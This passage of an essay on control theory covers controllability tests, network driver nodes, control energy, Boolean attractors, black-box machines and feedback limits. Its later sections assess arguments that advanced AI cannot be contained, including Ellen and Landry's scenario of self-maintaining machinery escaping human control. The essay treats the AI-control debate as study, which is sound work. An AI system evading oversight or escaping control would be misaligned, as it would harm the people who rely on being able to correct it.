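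The rubber bands fit this description well. By themselves, the bands allow any positions where k = v + d. A volunteer who keeps the knot on the dot allows only positions where v = −Gk. When the volunteer takes hold of the bands, both equations must hold at once, and neither determines which pen leads. Some people who watched the video in Willett and colleagues' study even thought the volunteer had been told to lead.

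Willems's account also makes precise Maturana's remark that an outside entity "only selects" among the changes that a structure makes possible. The intersection contains only histories already in B₁, so connecting a second system can remove histories but never add any. But a designer who can choose the second system may be able to remove every history except those that end where the designer wants.

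If Raginsky is right in *Biological Autonomy* that this account suits living things, it makes sense to ask whether an outsider could control a given cell. The answer may still be no, because the cell's laws may allow no history that ends in the state the outsider wants, or only histories in which the cell dies on the way. Biologists can find that out only by studying the cell.

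## When can a system be driven to a chosen state, according to control theory?

Controllability has an exact test when a system is linear, which means that its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and its inputs. Engineers write such a system as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

Here x is the list of n numbers that describe the state, u is the input, and A and B are tables of weights. A gives the effect of each number in x on every number at the next step, and B gives the effect of the input. Few real systems are exactly linear, but many behave almost linearly when changes are small, and most work on controlling networks starts from the linear case.

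### Two rooms and one air conditioner

Two rooms share a machine that warms or cools both by the same number of degrees, u. Let x1 be how many degrees warmer the front room is than the air outdoors, and x2 the same for the back room. Over an hour, the front room keeps half of its difference from outdoors, and the back room keeps a share b:

next x1 = 0.5·x1 + u

next x2 = b·x2 + u

Both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, and the goal is to make the front room one degree warmer and leave the back room unchanged. The machine always heats or cools both rooms by the same amount, but if b is 0.8, it can reach this goal in two steps. It first cools both rooms by 3.33 degrees. Over the next hour, the front room recovers to −1.67 and the back room to −2.67. The machine then warms both by 2.67 degrees, which leaves the front room at 1 and the back room at 0.

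The general test, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed in the 1960s, counts the independent directions in which inputs can push the state. An input at the last step changes the state by B times its size. The same input one step earlier changes it by AB, because the system has had a step to transform the effect, and so on back in time. Kalman's rank condition is that a system with n numbers in its state is controllable if and only if the matrix

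C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that n of its columns point in independent directions. For the two rooms, the columns are (1, 1) and (0.5, b). They point in different directions unless b is exactly 0.5. In that case, subtracting one room's equation from the other's gives

next (x1 − x2) = 0.5·(x1 − x2)

The input has dropped out, so nothing the machine does can affect the difference between the rooms.

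For every other value of b the system passes the test, but the inputs it needs vary enormously:

| Share b kept by the back room | First input | Second input | Sum of the squared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −3.33 | 2.67 | 18.2 |
| 0.51 | −100 | 51 | 12,601 |
| 0.5 | none works | none works | – |

With b at 0.51, the machine would have to cool both rooms by 100 degrees and then warm them by 51 to make one room a degree warmer than the other. The system is controllable in theory, but no air conditioner could do this. Spreading the job over more hours helps only somewhat, since the sum of the squared inputs never falls below about 4,160. The outsider also has to know b very precisely. If the back room keeps 0.52 of its difference instead, the same two inputs leave it a degree too cold. With b at 0.8, an error of the same size leaves it only 0.03 degrees too cold.

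Even if a system is controllable, the outsider may not be able to hold it in the chosen state. To keep the front room at one degree, the machine would have to add half a degree every hour, but to keep the back room at zero it would have to add nothing, so it can't do both. One input can be enough to bring a large system to any state. But Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, point out that holding quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities to hold.

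### Driver nodes

Checking Kalman's condition requires knowing the actual weights, but biologists who study a network of genes often know only which genes act on which, not how strongly. In 1974, C.-T. Lin considered only which weights are zero. He called a system structurally controllable if at least one choice of the other weights passes the rank test, and he proved that in that case almost every choice does, so weights picked at random have zero probability of failing. In the example of the rooms, the exception is when the two shares are equal. "Structural" here refers only to the wiring, which is much less than Maturana meant by structure.

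Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, applied the idea to real networks. They looked for the smallest set of nodes that must each receive their own outside signal to control the whole network, and called these driver nodes.

Suppose a hub acts on three followers, which act on nothing and change only when the hub changes them. All three receive the same signal. The hub can bring one of them to any chosen value, but the other two follow it, as the back room does when b is 0.5. The outsider must therefore send signals to the hub and two of the followers, so three of the four nodes are driver nodes. In a chain where each node acts on the next, a signal at the first node is enough. For a large network, a computer pairs each node with at most one of the nodes it acts on, gives no node more than one controller, and makes as many pairs as possible. The nodes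 left without a controller are the drivers.

A network often has more than one smallest set of driver nodes. In the example, any two followers will do, but the hub is always needed. *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks* (2019) describes the same pattern in general, where some nodes belong to every smallest set and others rarely belong to any.

According to MIT News, Liu and colleagues found that drivers make up around 80 per cent of the nodes in gene regulatory networks but only about 10 per cent in networks of neurons. Networks with few, unevenly distributed links were the hardest to control, and the drivers tended not to be the nodes with the most links. This fits the example, since a hub with many followers leaves most of them without a controller.

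Such figures sound discouraging for anyone who wants to direct a cell. In an organism with 20,000 genes, 80 per cent would mean 16,000 separate signals.

### Are so many inputs really necessary?

Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, replied that the 80 per cent figure seems to contradict biologists' finding that fewer than a dozen regulatory proteins can be enough to turn one type of cell into another. But Liu and colleagues counted the signals needed to produce any pattern of gene activity, including patterns that no cell has ever shown. A biologist turning a skin cell into a stem cell is aiming for a pattern that cells adopt anyway.

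Cowan and colleagues objected to the figure itself. Liu and colleagues' calculation assumes that a node keeps its value forever unless another node acts on it or the network data include a link from the node to itself. Real nodes rarely do this. Proteins break down, animals die, and neurons return to their resting activity. If each follower of a hub returns to its baseline at its own rate, the followers no longer move in step, and an outsider can exploit the difference, as with the two rooms.

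Cowan and colleagues proved that a single signal is then enough for any network. Their simplest proof connects the signal to every node and removes all the links between nodes. This stripped-down system passes the rank test if the nodes drift back at different rates. By Lin's theorem, the full network then passes it too for almost every choice of weights. The signal needs a direct connection only to a set of nodes from which all the others can be reached by following links.

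Changing one assumption thus reduces the number of signals needed from thousands to one. Cowan and colleagues call this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and take it as a reason to doubt that structural controllability is the right tool. They accept the original study's mathematics and concede that its assumption may be reasonable for events that happen too fast for the nodes to drift back. Their main complaint is that the method distinguishes only zero from non-zero, so it treats two rooms that respond almost identically like two that respond very differently. They argue that it matters more in practice whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable.

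### Control energy

Control theorists use the energy needed to steer a system as a measure of how close it is to being uncontrollable. They define this energy as the sum of the squared inputs. It need not be physical energy. In a social network, for example, it could represent the effort of changing a few people's opinions.

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, use a standard formula for the least energy that brings a linear system from zero to a target state g in T steps:

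least energy = gᵀ W⁻¹ g, where W = C Cᵀ

C is the matrix from Kalman's condition, with one block of columns for each of the T steps, and the raised T means swapping rows and columns. W is the controllability Gramian. Among all targets at distance 1 from zero, the hardest to reach requires input energy 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of W and measures how well inputs can push the state in its least accessible direction. If the system fails the rank test, λ is zero and no amount of energy can reach some targets. If it barely passes, λ is tiny and the hardest target requires a huge amount of energy.

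One example is a chain in which each node passes half of its value to the next and the outsider can act only on the first. The chain passes Kalman's test at any length, but the input needed doubles with each added node. To bring the last of ten nodes to a value of 1, the outsider has to put in 512 at the first, because the signal halves nine times on the way. With twenty nodes the input is 524,288, and its energy, the square of the input, is about 275 billion.

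Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a similar result for all stable networks in which influence is equally strong in both directions. If the number of controlled nodes stays the same while the network grows, the worst-case energy rises at least exponentially. For example, in a network of 1,000 nodes where the slowest disturbance shrinks by a tenth at each step, their formula gives a worst-case energy of at least about 218 million with ten controlled nodes. With a hundred, this lower limit drops to about 1.3. To keep the energy within a fixed bound, the outsider has to control a number of nodes proportional to the size of the network. This partly supports the pessimism of Liu and colleagues, though for a different reason. A single signal may be enough in principle, but an outsider with limited energy may still need to act on a large share of the nodes.

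*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) also reports that most of the real networks tested were structurally controllable but took enormous energy to control. The energy needed grew exponentially with the length of the chains along which the signals travelled. Adding more signals along these chains than structural theory requires reduced the energy needed.

Driving a system to its target quickly takes even more energy. In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) calculated how the energy depends on the time available when the outsider controls a single node. In one network of only 20 nodes, the worst-case energy for short times fell with about the 36th power of the time, so halving the time would multiply the energy by nearly 70 billion. They explain that the signal reaches the other nodes only indirectly, which forces the system to take a roundabout route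 to its target.

If there is plenty of time, the energy needed depends on where the network would go by itself. If it would return to the target state anyway, the energy falls towards zero, because the outsider only has to wait. If it would not, the worst-case energy levels off at a positive amount, however long the outsider waits. The outsider also needs less energy when fewer nodes have to reach chosen values. In *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016), the least energy needed fell exponentially as the number of these nodes went down.

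### The same wiring with different rules

Genes and neurons often respond in an all-or-nothing way that linear systems can't capture. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2015) tested the wiring-based methods on Boolean networks. Each node in these networks is on or off, and a logical rule determines its next value from the nodes that act on it. The outsider can flip certain nodes at any step.

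In one of Gates and Rocha's networks, node 1 acts on nodes 2 and 3, and node 2 also acts on node 3. They found that a signal at node 1 gives full control under only 8 of the 64 sets of rules that fit this wiring, although judging from the wiring alone, it should control the whole network.

Suppose a network has three on/off nodes. Node 2 copies node 1's state from the previous step, and node 3 comes on if nodes 1 and 2 were both on a step earlier. Whenever node 3 comes on, node 1 must have been on a step before, so node 2 is now on as well. Someone who can flip only node 1 can therefore never turn node 3 on while node 2 is off. If node 3 instead comes on when exactly one of the other two was on a step earlier, the same person can reach all eight combinations, although the wiring hasn't changed.

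The methods did no better on models of real organisms. For a model of 17 genes and proteins that lay out body segments in fruit fly embryos, structural controllability predicted that four drivers would give full control, but the predicted sets could reach, on average, at most about 7 per cent of the possible states. For a 12-node model of cell division in yeast, the method identified a single driver, which could reach about 2 per cent of the possible states.

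Gates and Rocha also tested a weaker form of control, moving a network from any of its long-term patterns to any other. In the fruit fly model this took three nodes, one fewer than the method had predicted for full control. Two of the three are signals from neighbouring cells. The yeast model needed four nodes for the same task. Predictions from the wiring alone therefore overestimated what an outsider could do in general, and in the fly they also overestimated how many nodes this more useful task required.

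Boolean networks have an exact test of controllability, but it involves rewriting the network as a linear system of size 2ᴺ, where N is the number of nodes. For 30 nodes, that size is more than a billion. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) notes that finding a sequence of inputs that leads to a chosen state is NP-hard for Boolean networks in general, so no known method is fast for every large network. Exceptions include tree-shaped networks.

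### Choosing among attractors

The long-term patterns that Gates and Rocha moved systems between are attractors. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a system moves towards and stays in if left alone. Its basin is the set of all states that lead to it. Many biologists follow Stuart Kauffman in treating the body's cell types as attractors of a single gene network.

A system can be driven to a particular attractor without setting every node to its final value. Once the system is in that attractor's basin, its own dynamics will carry it to the attractor. *Controlling Complex Networks with Compensatory Perturbations* (2011) interprets the reprogramming of mature cells in this way. A temporary dose of a few proteins can return these cells to a stem-cell state, so that state may have been stable all along.

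Two genes that switch each other off are the simplest example. At every step, each gene turns on if the other was off and turns off if the other was on. One attractor has A on and B off, and another has B on and A off. The genes can also cycle between both being on and both being off.

Suppose B is on and an experimenter wants A on instead. The experimenter only needs to hold A on for one step. B then turns off and no longer suppresses A, so A stays on when the experimenter stops holding it on. Zañudo and Albert (2014), in *Cell fate reprogramming by control of intracellular network dynamics*, developed a method for finding such temporary interventions in large networks. In their models, the interventions brought every starting state to the target, and the network stayed there afterwards. They applied the method to a network involved in leukaemia and to one that determines which type of helper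 T cell, a kind of immune cell, develops.

An outsider can select an attractor without knowing all the rules. In *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016), Zañudo, Yang and Albert look for a set of nodes whose removal breaks every loop in the network. If an outsider makes these nodes behave as they do in the target attractor, no remaining loop can sustain a different pattern, so the rest of the network settles into that attractor too. In the two-gene network, controlling either gene is enough. The method works for a broad class of non-linear systems. Identifying the nodes requires only the wiring, but the outsider must also know how they behave in the target attractor.

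### Why a few nodes are usually enough

Borriello and Daniels (2021), in *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks*, measured how many nodes must be held fixed to drive a network to a chosen attractor. They used 49 published models of biological networks, with between 5 and 73 nodes each, covering processes such as cell division and programmed cell death in organisms ranging from bacteria to humans. For each attractor, they looked for the control kernel, the smallest set of nodes that, when held at their values in that attractor, leads the network to it from every starting state.

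The kernels typically had fewer than about a dozen nodes, even in the largest networks. Their average size was close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of attractors. By this rule, a network with 100 attractors would need a kernel of about seven nodes, whether the network has fifty nodes or thousands.

The logarithm comes from repeated halving. If about half of a network's attractors have a certain gene on, holding that gene on rules out the other half. Holding a second gene leaves about a quarter, and seven halvings reduce 100 attractors to one. The outsider has to supply only enough information to pick out one attractor, and the network's own rules set the remaining nodes.

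Borriello and Daniels checked whether real models behave this neatly. Some nodes, such as those that represent signals from other cells, keep whatever value they have, so the outsider always has to set them. Other nodes have to be set to distinguish the target from the remaining attractors. Holding nodes fixed can also create new attractors, and the outsider may need to hold further nodes to remove them. In the 49 models, these extra nodes usually made up only a small part of the kernel. A rough calculation suggests why. If the rules were random, each of the 2ᵏ states of a network with k free nodes would have a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being its own successor, so only about one steady state would be expected to remain.

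The evidence comes from models rather than from experiments on cells. It also leaves out networks too large for the researchers' computers, and two networks in which longer searches kept finding new attractors, mostly cycles that no fixed intervention could select. Borriello and Daniels say the models may be easy to control partly because biologists design them to be easy to interpret. Still, most of the random networks they tested followed the same rule, so it probably doesn't depend only on how biologists design models.

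They also found exceptions to the logarithmic rule. Mathematicians can construct a set of attractors from a geometric object called a finite projective plane, and selecting one attractor in a million from this set would require holding about 1,000 nodes, where the rule gives 20. A less contrived exception is a network in which active nodes tend to switch others on. The state with every node off is then a steady state, but the slightest disturbance leads away from it, so an outsider who wants that state may have to hold nearly every node. *Difficult control is related to instability in biologically inspired Boolean networks* (2024) also connects difficult control with instability.

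A large basin can also make other states harder to reach. In the yeast model, most starting states lead to the normal cycle of cell division, so that cycle is easy to restore. Gates and Rocha found that, for the same reason, the network is hard to move to any of its rarer patterns, and only a few nodes could do so by themselves.

Finding a kernel is NP-hard even when the kernel is small. *Modular Control of Boolean Network Models* reduces the work by splitting a network into modules, skipping those that cannot contribute to control and searching the rest separately. The paper uses this method to find a smallest set of control nodes for a model of a blood cancer.

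### What attractors don't offer

Choosing among attractors requires so little intervention because it can reach only the patterns that the system would sustain without help, whereas a system that meets Kalman's condition can be driven to any state. If no attractor of a diseased cell's network corresponds to a healthy state, this method cannot cure the cell.

Some attractors also cannot be reached by holding a gene fixed. In the two-gene network, both genes change value during the cycle, so fixing either one cannot produce it. An experimenter would have to switch a gene on and off in time with the cycle. This cycle also depends on both genes changing at the same moment. If they change one at a time, the cycle disappears and only the two steady states remain.

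To keep both genes on permanently, an experimenter has to hold both of them, and when the experimenter stops, the genes switch each other off again. Holding a gene temporarily rewrites its rule as a constant. To keep both genes on without holding them, the experimenter would have to rewrite the rules permanently, for example by removing the link through which one gene suppresses the other.

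## Can a system be steered by someone who does not know how it works inside?

Kalman's test requires the weights of a linear system, and the methods for choosing among attractors require at least the wiring and some knowledge of the target. People often have to act without this information, seeing only what goes into a system and what comes out. Heinz von Foerster, at whose laboratory Maturana wrote his 1969 report, argued that it can be impossible to work out even a small machine's rule from its inputs and outputs alone.

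### Machines with a memory

Von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, called a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output. A trivial machine that adds 2 always turns 5 into 7. A non-trivial machine has internal states, and an input can change the state as well as produce an output, so the same input may have a different effect next time. The desk fan is non-trivial because pressing Step can start or stop it.

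In *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, Nizami (2020) describes another of von Foerster's examples, a machine with two internal states that takes letters as input and returns 0 or 1. Entering S repeatedly gives 1, 0, 1, 0, because each S switches the machine to its other state. Entering U, S, A gives either 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, depending on the machine's starting state.

To define such a machine, its designer fills in a table with one entry for every combination of internal state and input. Each entry names the next state and the output, so there are states × outputs ways to fill it. The number of possible machines is therefore

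(states × outputs)^(states × inputs)

| Inputs | Outputs | Internal states | Possible machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 (no memory) | 4⁴ = 256 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4⁸ = 65,536 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16¹⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Von Foerster recalled that Ashby once built a machine with four inputs, four outputs and four states and gave graduate students a night to work it out. In the morning they were still trying, and Ashby told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities. The formula for counting such machines gives a much smaller number, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but checking them at one per microsecond would still take about 585,000 years. For slightly larger machines, the time would exceed the age of the universe. Von Foerster called the problem "transcomputational" and our ignorance of such machines fundamental.

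That conclusion is too strong, because nobody has to check the machines one at a time. If the students could have seen the internal state, they would have needed only sixteen observations, one for each entry in the table, plus the presses to move between entries.

Elimination also works when the state is hidden, provided the observer knows that the machine has at most four states. If two candidate machines would respond differently to some sequence of inputs, the observer enters that sequence, and the response rules out at least one of them. Since the list of candidates is finite, repeating this eventually leaves only candidates that would respond identically to all future inputs. The observer may still not know which one is in the box but can predict what it will do, and can therefore steer it to any output it can still produce.

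But elimination can take a very long time. A lock with a ten-digit code needs only eleven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, but its output stays the same until it opens, so a stranger may have to try ten billion codes. Experimenting can also do damage, for example by blowing a fuse. And an observer who can't put an upper limit on the number of states can never be certain of the rule, because a machine that has behaved consistently for a million presses could be counting them and change its behavior later. These difficulties depend less on the number of possible machines than on how much the observer learns from each output and whether a bad experiment can be undone.

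Von Foerster described a way to predict a machine without analysing it. If each output becomes the next input, the machine may settle down. Entering any positive number into a calculator and repeatedly pressing the square root key leads to 1. Repeated tenth roots also lead to 1, so an observer cannot tell from the result which operation produced it, but can predict the next number after watching the display for a while. The observer has found an attractor without knowing the rule. To steer the machine, the observer must also find out which inputs move it from one attractor to another.

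### How many responses does a regulator need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits what an outsider can achieve even with full knowledge of the system. By variety he meant the number of different possibilities. A disturbance comes first, the regulator sees it and responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. Ashby assumed that if the regulator always made the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. It follows that

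number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain, because the regulator has to use the same response against at least 4 disturbances, and by assumption those 4 lead to different outcomes.

Suppose someone turns a dial to one of twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11, and a regulator can then turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 positions. The regulator can ensure that the dial always ends at 0, 3, 6 or 9, but it cannot reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than four. To bring the dial to 0 every time, it would need twelve different responses.

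A controller can be simpler than the system it controls, because the law depends on Ashby's assumption, which often fails. A roof keeps a floor dry whatever pattern the raindrops fall in, because one response gives the same outcome for every disturbance. A regulator also needs fewer responses when several outcomes are acceptable. Three are enough if the dial can end at 0, 3, 6 or 9. A regulator with few responses can also use them repeatedly. If nobody disturbs the dial again, turning it back by up to two positions at a time brings it to 0 within six moves.

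### Does a good regulator need a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. This good regulator theorem seems to imply that someone who does not know how a system works, and so has no model of it, cannot steer it well.

Conant and Ashby proved a weaker claim. They called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and showed that the simplest good regulators always respond the same way to the same state of the system. The dial's regulator does this. For example, it turns the dial back one position from 1, 4, 7 and 10. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because each state of the system corresponds to one of the regulator's responses.

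*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out, as John Baez did in 2016 and John Wentworth in 2021, that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Regulators that are may work just as well without being models in this sense. The correspondence is also a very weak standard for a model. A regulator can meet it by giving the same response in every state, or by following a list of responses found by trial and error.

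The 2025 paper repairs the theorem by changing the definition of having a model. Every good regulator has a model under the new definition, but that model may be trivial, which accounts for regulators that seem to work without one. The repaired theorem therefore does not rule out regulating a system whose workings nobody understands.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the stronger version, that regulation requires an internal model, and gives the thermostat as an example. A simple thermostat has a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, since each temperature corresponds to "on" or "off". But nothing in it represents the walls, the weather or the boiler, and its owner can keep a room at 20 degrees without knowing anything about them either.

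### How much ignorance can feedback make up for?

For one class of systems, mathematicians have an exact answer. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied systems with a single output, y, that follow the rule

next y = f(y) + u + noise

The controller sees y and chooses the input u, but knows neither f nor the limit on the noise. A controller who knew f could cancel it by setting u to −f(y), however steep f was. Without that knowledge, the controller has to learn about f while steering, and each mistake may send y somewhere it has never been.

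Xie and Guo measured the controller's uncertainty by a number L, which describes how steep f can be over long distances. If two values of y are far apart, f can multiply the distance between them by at most about L. Jumps of limited size don't affect L, so any f that stays within fixed bounds has an L of 0.

They proved that if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914, a single feedback rule keeps y within bounds for every f in the class, from any starting point. If L is at or above this value, then for every feedback rule there is some f in the class that makes y grow without limit.

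This is an impressive result for feedback, since a system with a slope of 2.9 and no controller can nearly triple a deviation at every step. Yet the control rule Guo describes in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* is simple. The controller finds the past value of y closest to the present one and uses the effect f had then as an estimate of its effect now. It then picks the u that, by that estimate, would bring y to the middle of the range visited so far. If the present value is very close to a past one, the estimate is accurate enough for the controller to aim at a chosen target instead.

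A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the latest y fell outside the range visited before and widened it from W₀ to W₁. The nearest past value is then W₁ − W₀ away, so the controller's guess about f may be wrong by L times that distance. The controller aims for the middle of the range, which is W₁/2 from either edge. Leaving noise aside, the worst case is a new range of width

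W₂ = W₁ + L(W₁ − W₀) − W₁/2

Starting from widths of 1 and 2, repeated use of this formula gives:

| L | Widths at successive steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 2.75 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |

When L is 2, the formula eventually gives a width smaller than the previous one, so even the worst error leaves y inside the range already visited, where the controller can use past values. When L is 3, the worst errors keep taking y outside that range, which doubles at every step. Xie and Guo showed that the whole problem reduces to an equation of this type, whose solutions stop growing only if L is below 3/2 + √2.

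Knowing more about f lets the controller handle systems in which f grows faster. Guo considers a controller who knows the shape of f but not the constant that multiplies it. Feedback then works if f grows more slowly than the fourth power of y, but can fail if f grows at that rate or faster. This limit depends on noise, because without it the controller could work out the constant and cancel f.

Observing the system more often also helps. For systems that run continuously while the controller checks them at intervals, Guo multiplies the slope by the length of the interval. If the result is below about 1.39, some rule can stabilise every system in the class, but if it is above 7.53, no rule can. The range between these values was still unresolved when he wrote.

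Most systems that people want to steer have more than one output. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) raised the question of whether networks have a limit like the one Xie and Guo found. A preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (Liu, 2026), proves that such a limit exists for systems of many interacting quantities, even when the controller can act on each quantity separately. The limit falls towards 1 as the number of quantities grows. It is at least 1.4 with two quantities, below 1.141 with 100, and below 1.01975 with 1,000. A controller who knows nothing else about a large system can therefore guarantee stability only if the system hardly amplifies differences.

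These limits apply to guarantees that cover every system in the class. For each rule, some f defeats it, but a particular system with a much steeper f may still be easy to control, especially for someone who knows a little about it. Arguments that nobody could control advanced AI often depend on the same distinction between controlling every system in a class and controlling a particular one.

### Is a harmful program impossible to recognise?

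Alfonseca and colleagues based one such argument on computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out. Their paper *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. To contain a superintelligence, they reasoned, someone would need a program that decides whether running any program R on any data D would harm people. They argued that no such checker can exist:

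1. Take any harmless program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, harms people.
3. The new program is harmful if and only if T finishes.
4. A checker that could recognise every harmful program could therefore tell whether any such T finishes.
5. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell this in every case, so there can be no such checker.

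"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that containment is "incomputable". The proof does not depend on anything specific to harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice showed that the same reasoning applies to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so it doesn't show that every AI system is beyond control. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that advanced AI is uncontrollable, agrees in his survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". A developer needs to be sure only about the program they intend to run, and can write it so that people can check it. For example, people can verify that a program which only adds two numbers will stop.

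Developers can also refuse to run any program that their checker fails to clear. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that must stay within a limit on refunds. For arbitrary programs, no analysis of such a rule can be sound (clear only programs that obey the rule), complete (clear all of them) and decidable (always reach an answer) at once. A developer who gives up completeness will reject some safe programs, which may be a serious drawback, but will let no unsafe ones through. In the extreme case, a developer who runs no programs at all avoids every harmful one without having to determine which are harmful.

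Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet some standard given its inputs. But developers can build an unlimited number of aligned systems from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues also want the design to guarantee that the system always halts. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) likewise recommends building safety into a system's structure and using checks on its behaviour as a supplement.

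More recent impossibility proofs do not refute this reply. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends the limit to AI systems that check other programs, so a more intelligent checker would still be subject to it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's proof that formal systems of arithmetic leave some statements undecided, but neither theorem rules out a proof about a particular program. The claim in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is also compatible with such a proof, since a rulebook that misses some safe programs may still certify the one a developer wants to run.

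It is much harder to say whether anyone can build a verified system that is also useful. No one has proved that a large neural network will never harm people, mainly because it is difficult to state exactly what counts as harm and to predict what people will do with the network's output. Turing's theorem is less of an obstacle, because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so the calculation always finishes. A system that writes and runs its own programs brings back the general problem, unless its developers restrict which programs it can run or for how long.

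### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy has other reasons for thinking that AI is uncontrollable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) divides the argument he made in a podcast episode into separate premises. AI systems will keep improving and will eventually modify themselves. Keeping them safe forever would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex software. Formal verification never gives complete certainty, least of all about a system that can change its own code or store parts of it elsewhere. People could not learn from an existential disaster the way they can from an ordinary security failure. Yampolskiy concludes that permanent control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

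The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because perpetual motion would break a law of physics, while no known law forbids a machine from staying safe. The argument also assumes that safety requires bug-free software. Xie and Guo's controller keeps y within bounds even though its estimates of f are repeatedly wrong, because the system remains steerable after each error. Likewise, engineers may be able to design an AI system in which no single bug leads to catastrophe.

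Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for long periods. If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is only about 37 per cent. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. So lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling. His premises give reasons to doubt that it will, especially if systems rewrite themselves, but they don't show that it can't. Yampolskiy has also stressed that nobody has proved advanced AI to be controllable. The lack of proof is a good reason for caution when a failure would be irreversible, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

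### Can feedback keep up with a machine that maintains itself?

Remmelt Ellen, who works in AI safety, and his mentor Forrest Landry argue from the limits of feedback. They have in mind machinery that learns, maintains itself and produces its own parts without human help, which would bring it close to autonomy in Varela's sense. Their argument has four main steps:

1. To control such machinery, something has to sense its effects on the world, model them, predict where they lead, compare the prediction with what people need, and correct the difference. Each of these stages misses some of the effects.
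2. Some of the missed effects happen to help the machinery's parts survive or multiply. Such effects accumulate over time, much as useful traits do in evolution.
3. Artificial parts need different conditions from human bodies, and tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures.
4. The machinery will therefore gradually make the planet unfit for people, even if its makers gave it good aims.

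A defender of the argument says its most disputed premise is that holding back this evolution takes more control than any system can have.

The obvious weakness is that nobody has measured either side of that comparison. Control always misses something, but that doesn't show it misses too much. A thermostat works without sensing the weather, and the volunteer with the rubber bands kept the knot in place without predicting the demonstrator's movements. Evolution also needs variations that survive copying. Engineers can check copies of software for errors and discard the faulty ones, and if they catch nearly all the errors, few variations remain for selection to act on.

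Defenders answer that selection acts on every effect of the machinery, including those nobody thought to monitor. They compare the machinery to jet planes. Engineers have become very good at preventing crashes, but have made far less effort to control what aviation does to society and the climate. The comparison fairly shows that a device can meet its specification without being safe in its wider effects. Liu's result lends this point a little support, since blind feedback tolerates less amplification as the number of interacting quantities grows. But that result describes the worst case for a controller who knows almost nothing about the system, and the people who build AI know more than that.

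Ellen and Landry's premise therefore remains a conjecture. Ellen does not claim to settle it in his summary of the argument, where he leaves out the formal reasoning and calls for research into whether the problem can be solved. The argument applies only once machinery no longer needs people to make and repair its parts. Until then, people can still decide not to build such machinery, and Ellen holds that the risk of losing control is reason enough never to build it.

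## How far have experimenters directed cells and animals?

Biologists have made chosen changes in cells and animals without a complete table of their states. They can turn a blood cell into a stem cell, or make a flatworm grow a head where its tail used to be. They directed these changes to the extent that they determined the results themselves.

An experimenter *specifies* a result if the treatment alone determines it. Maturana held that such "instructive interactions" never occur. An experimenter *selects* a result by bringing the organism into a condition that it can already adopt and sustain by itself. An experimenter *alters the repertoire* by changing the organism so that it can later do something new, or respond to something that previously had no effect on it.

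Experiments can help tell these apart. If the same treatment affects two kinds of organism differently, the treatment did not specify the result. If the result lasts after the treatment ends, the organism can sustain it. If an organism looks the same as before but reacts to the same event in a new way, its repertoire may have changed. However, a hidden change of state can have the same effect, as the desk fan's Step button shows.

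### Turning mature cells into stem cells

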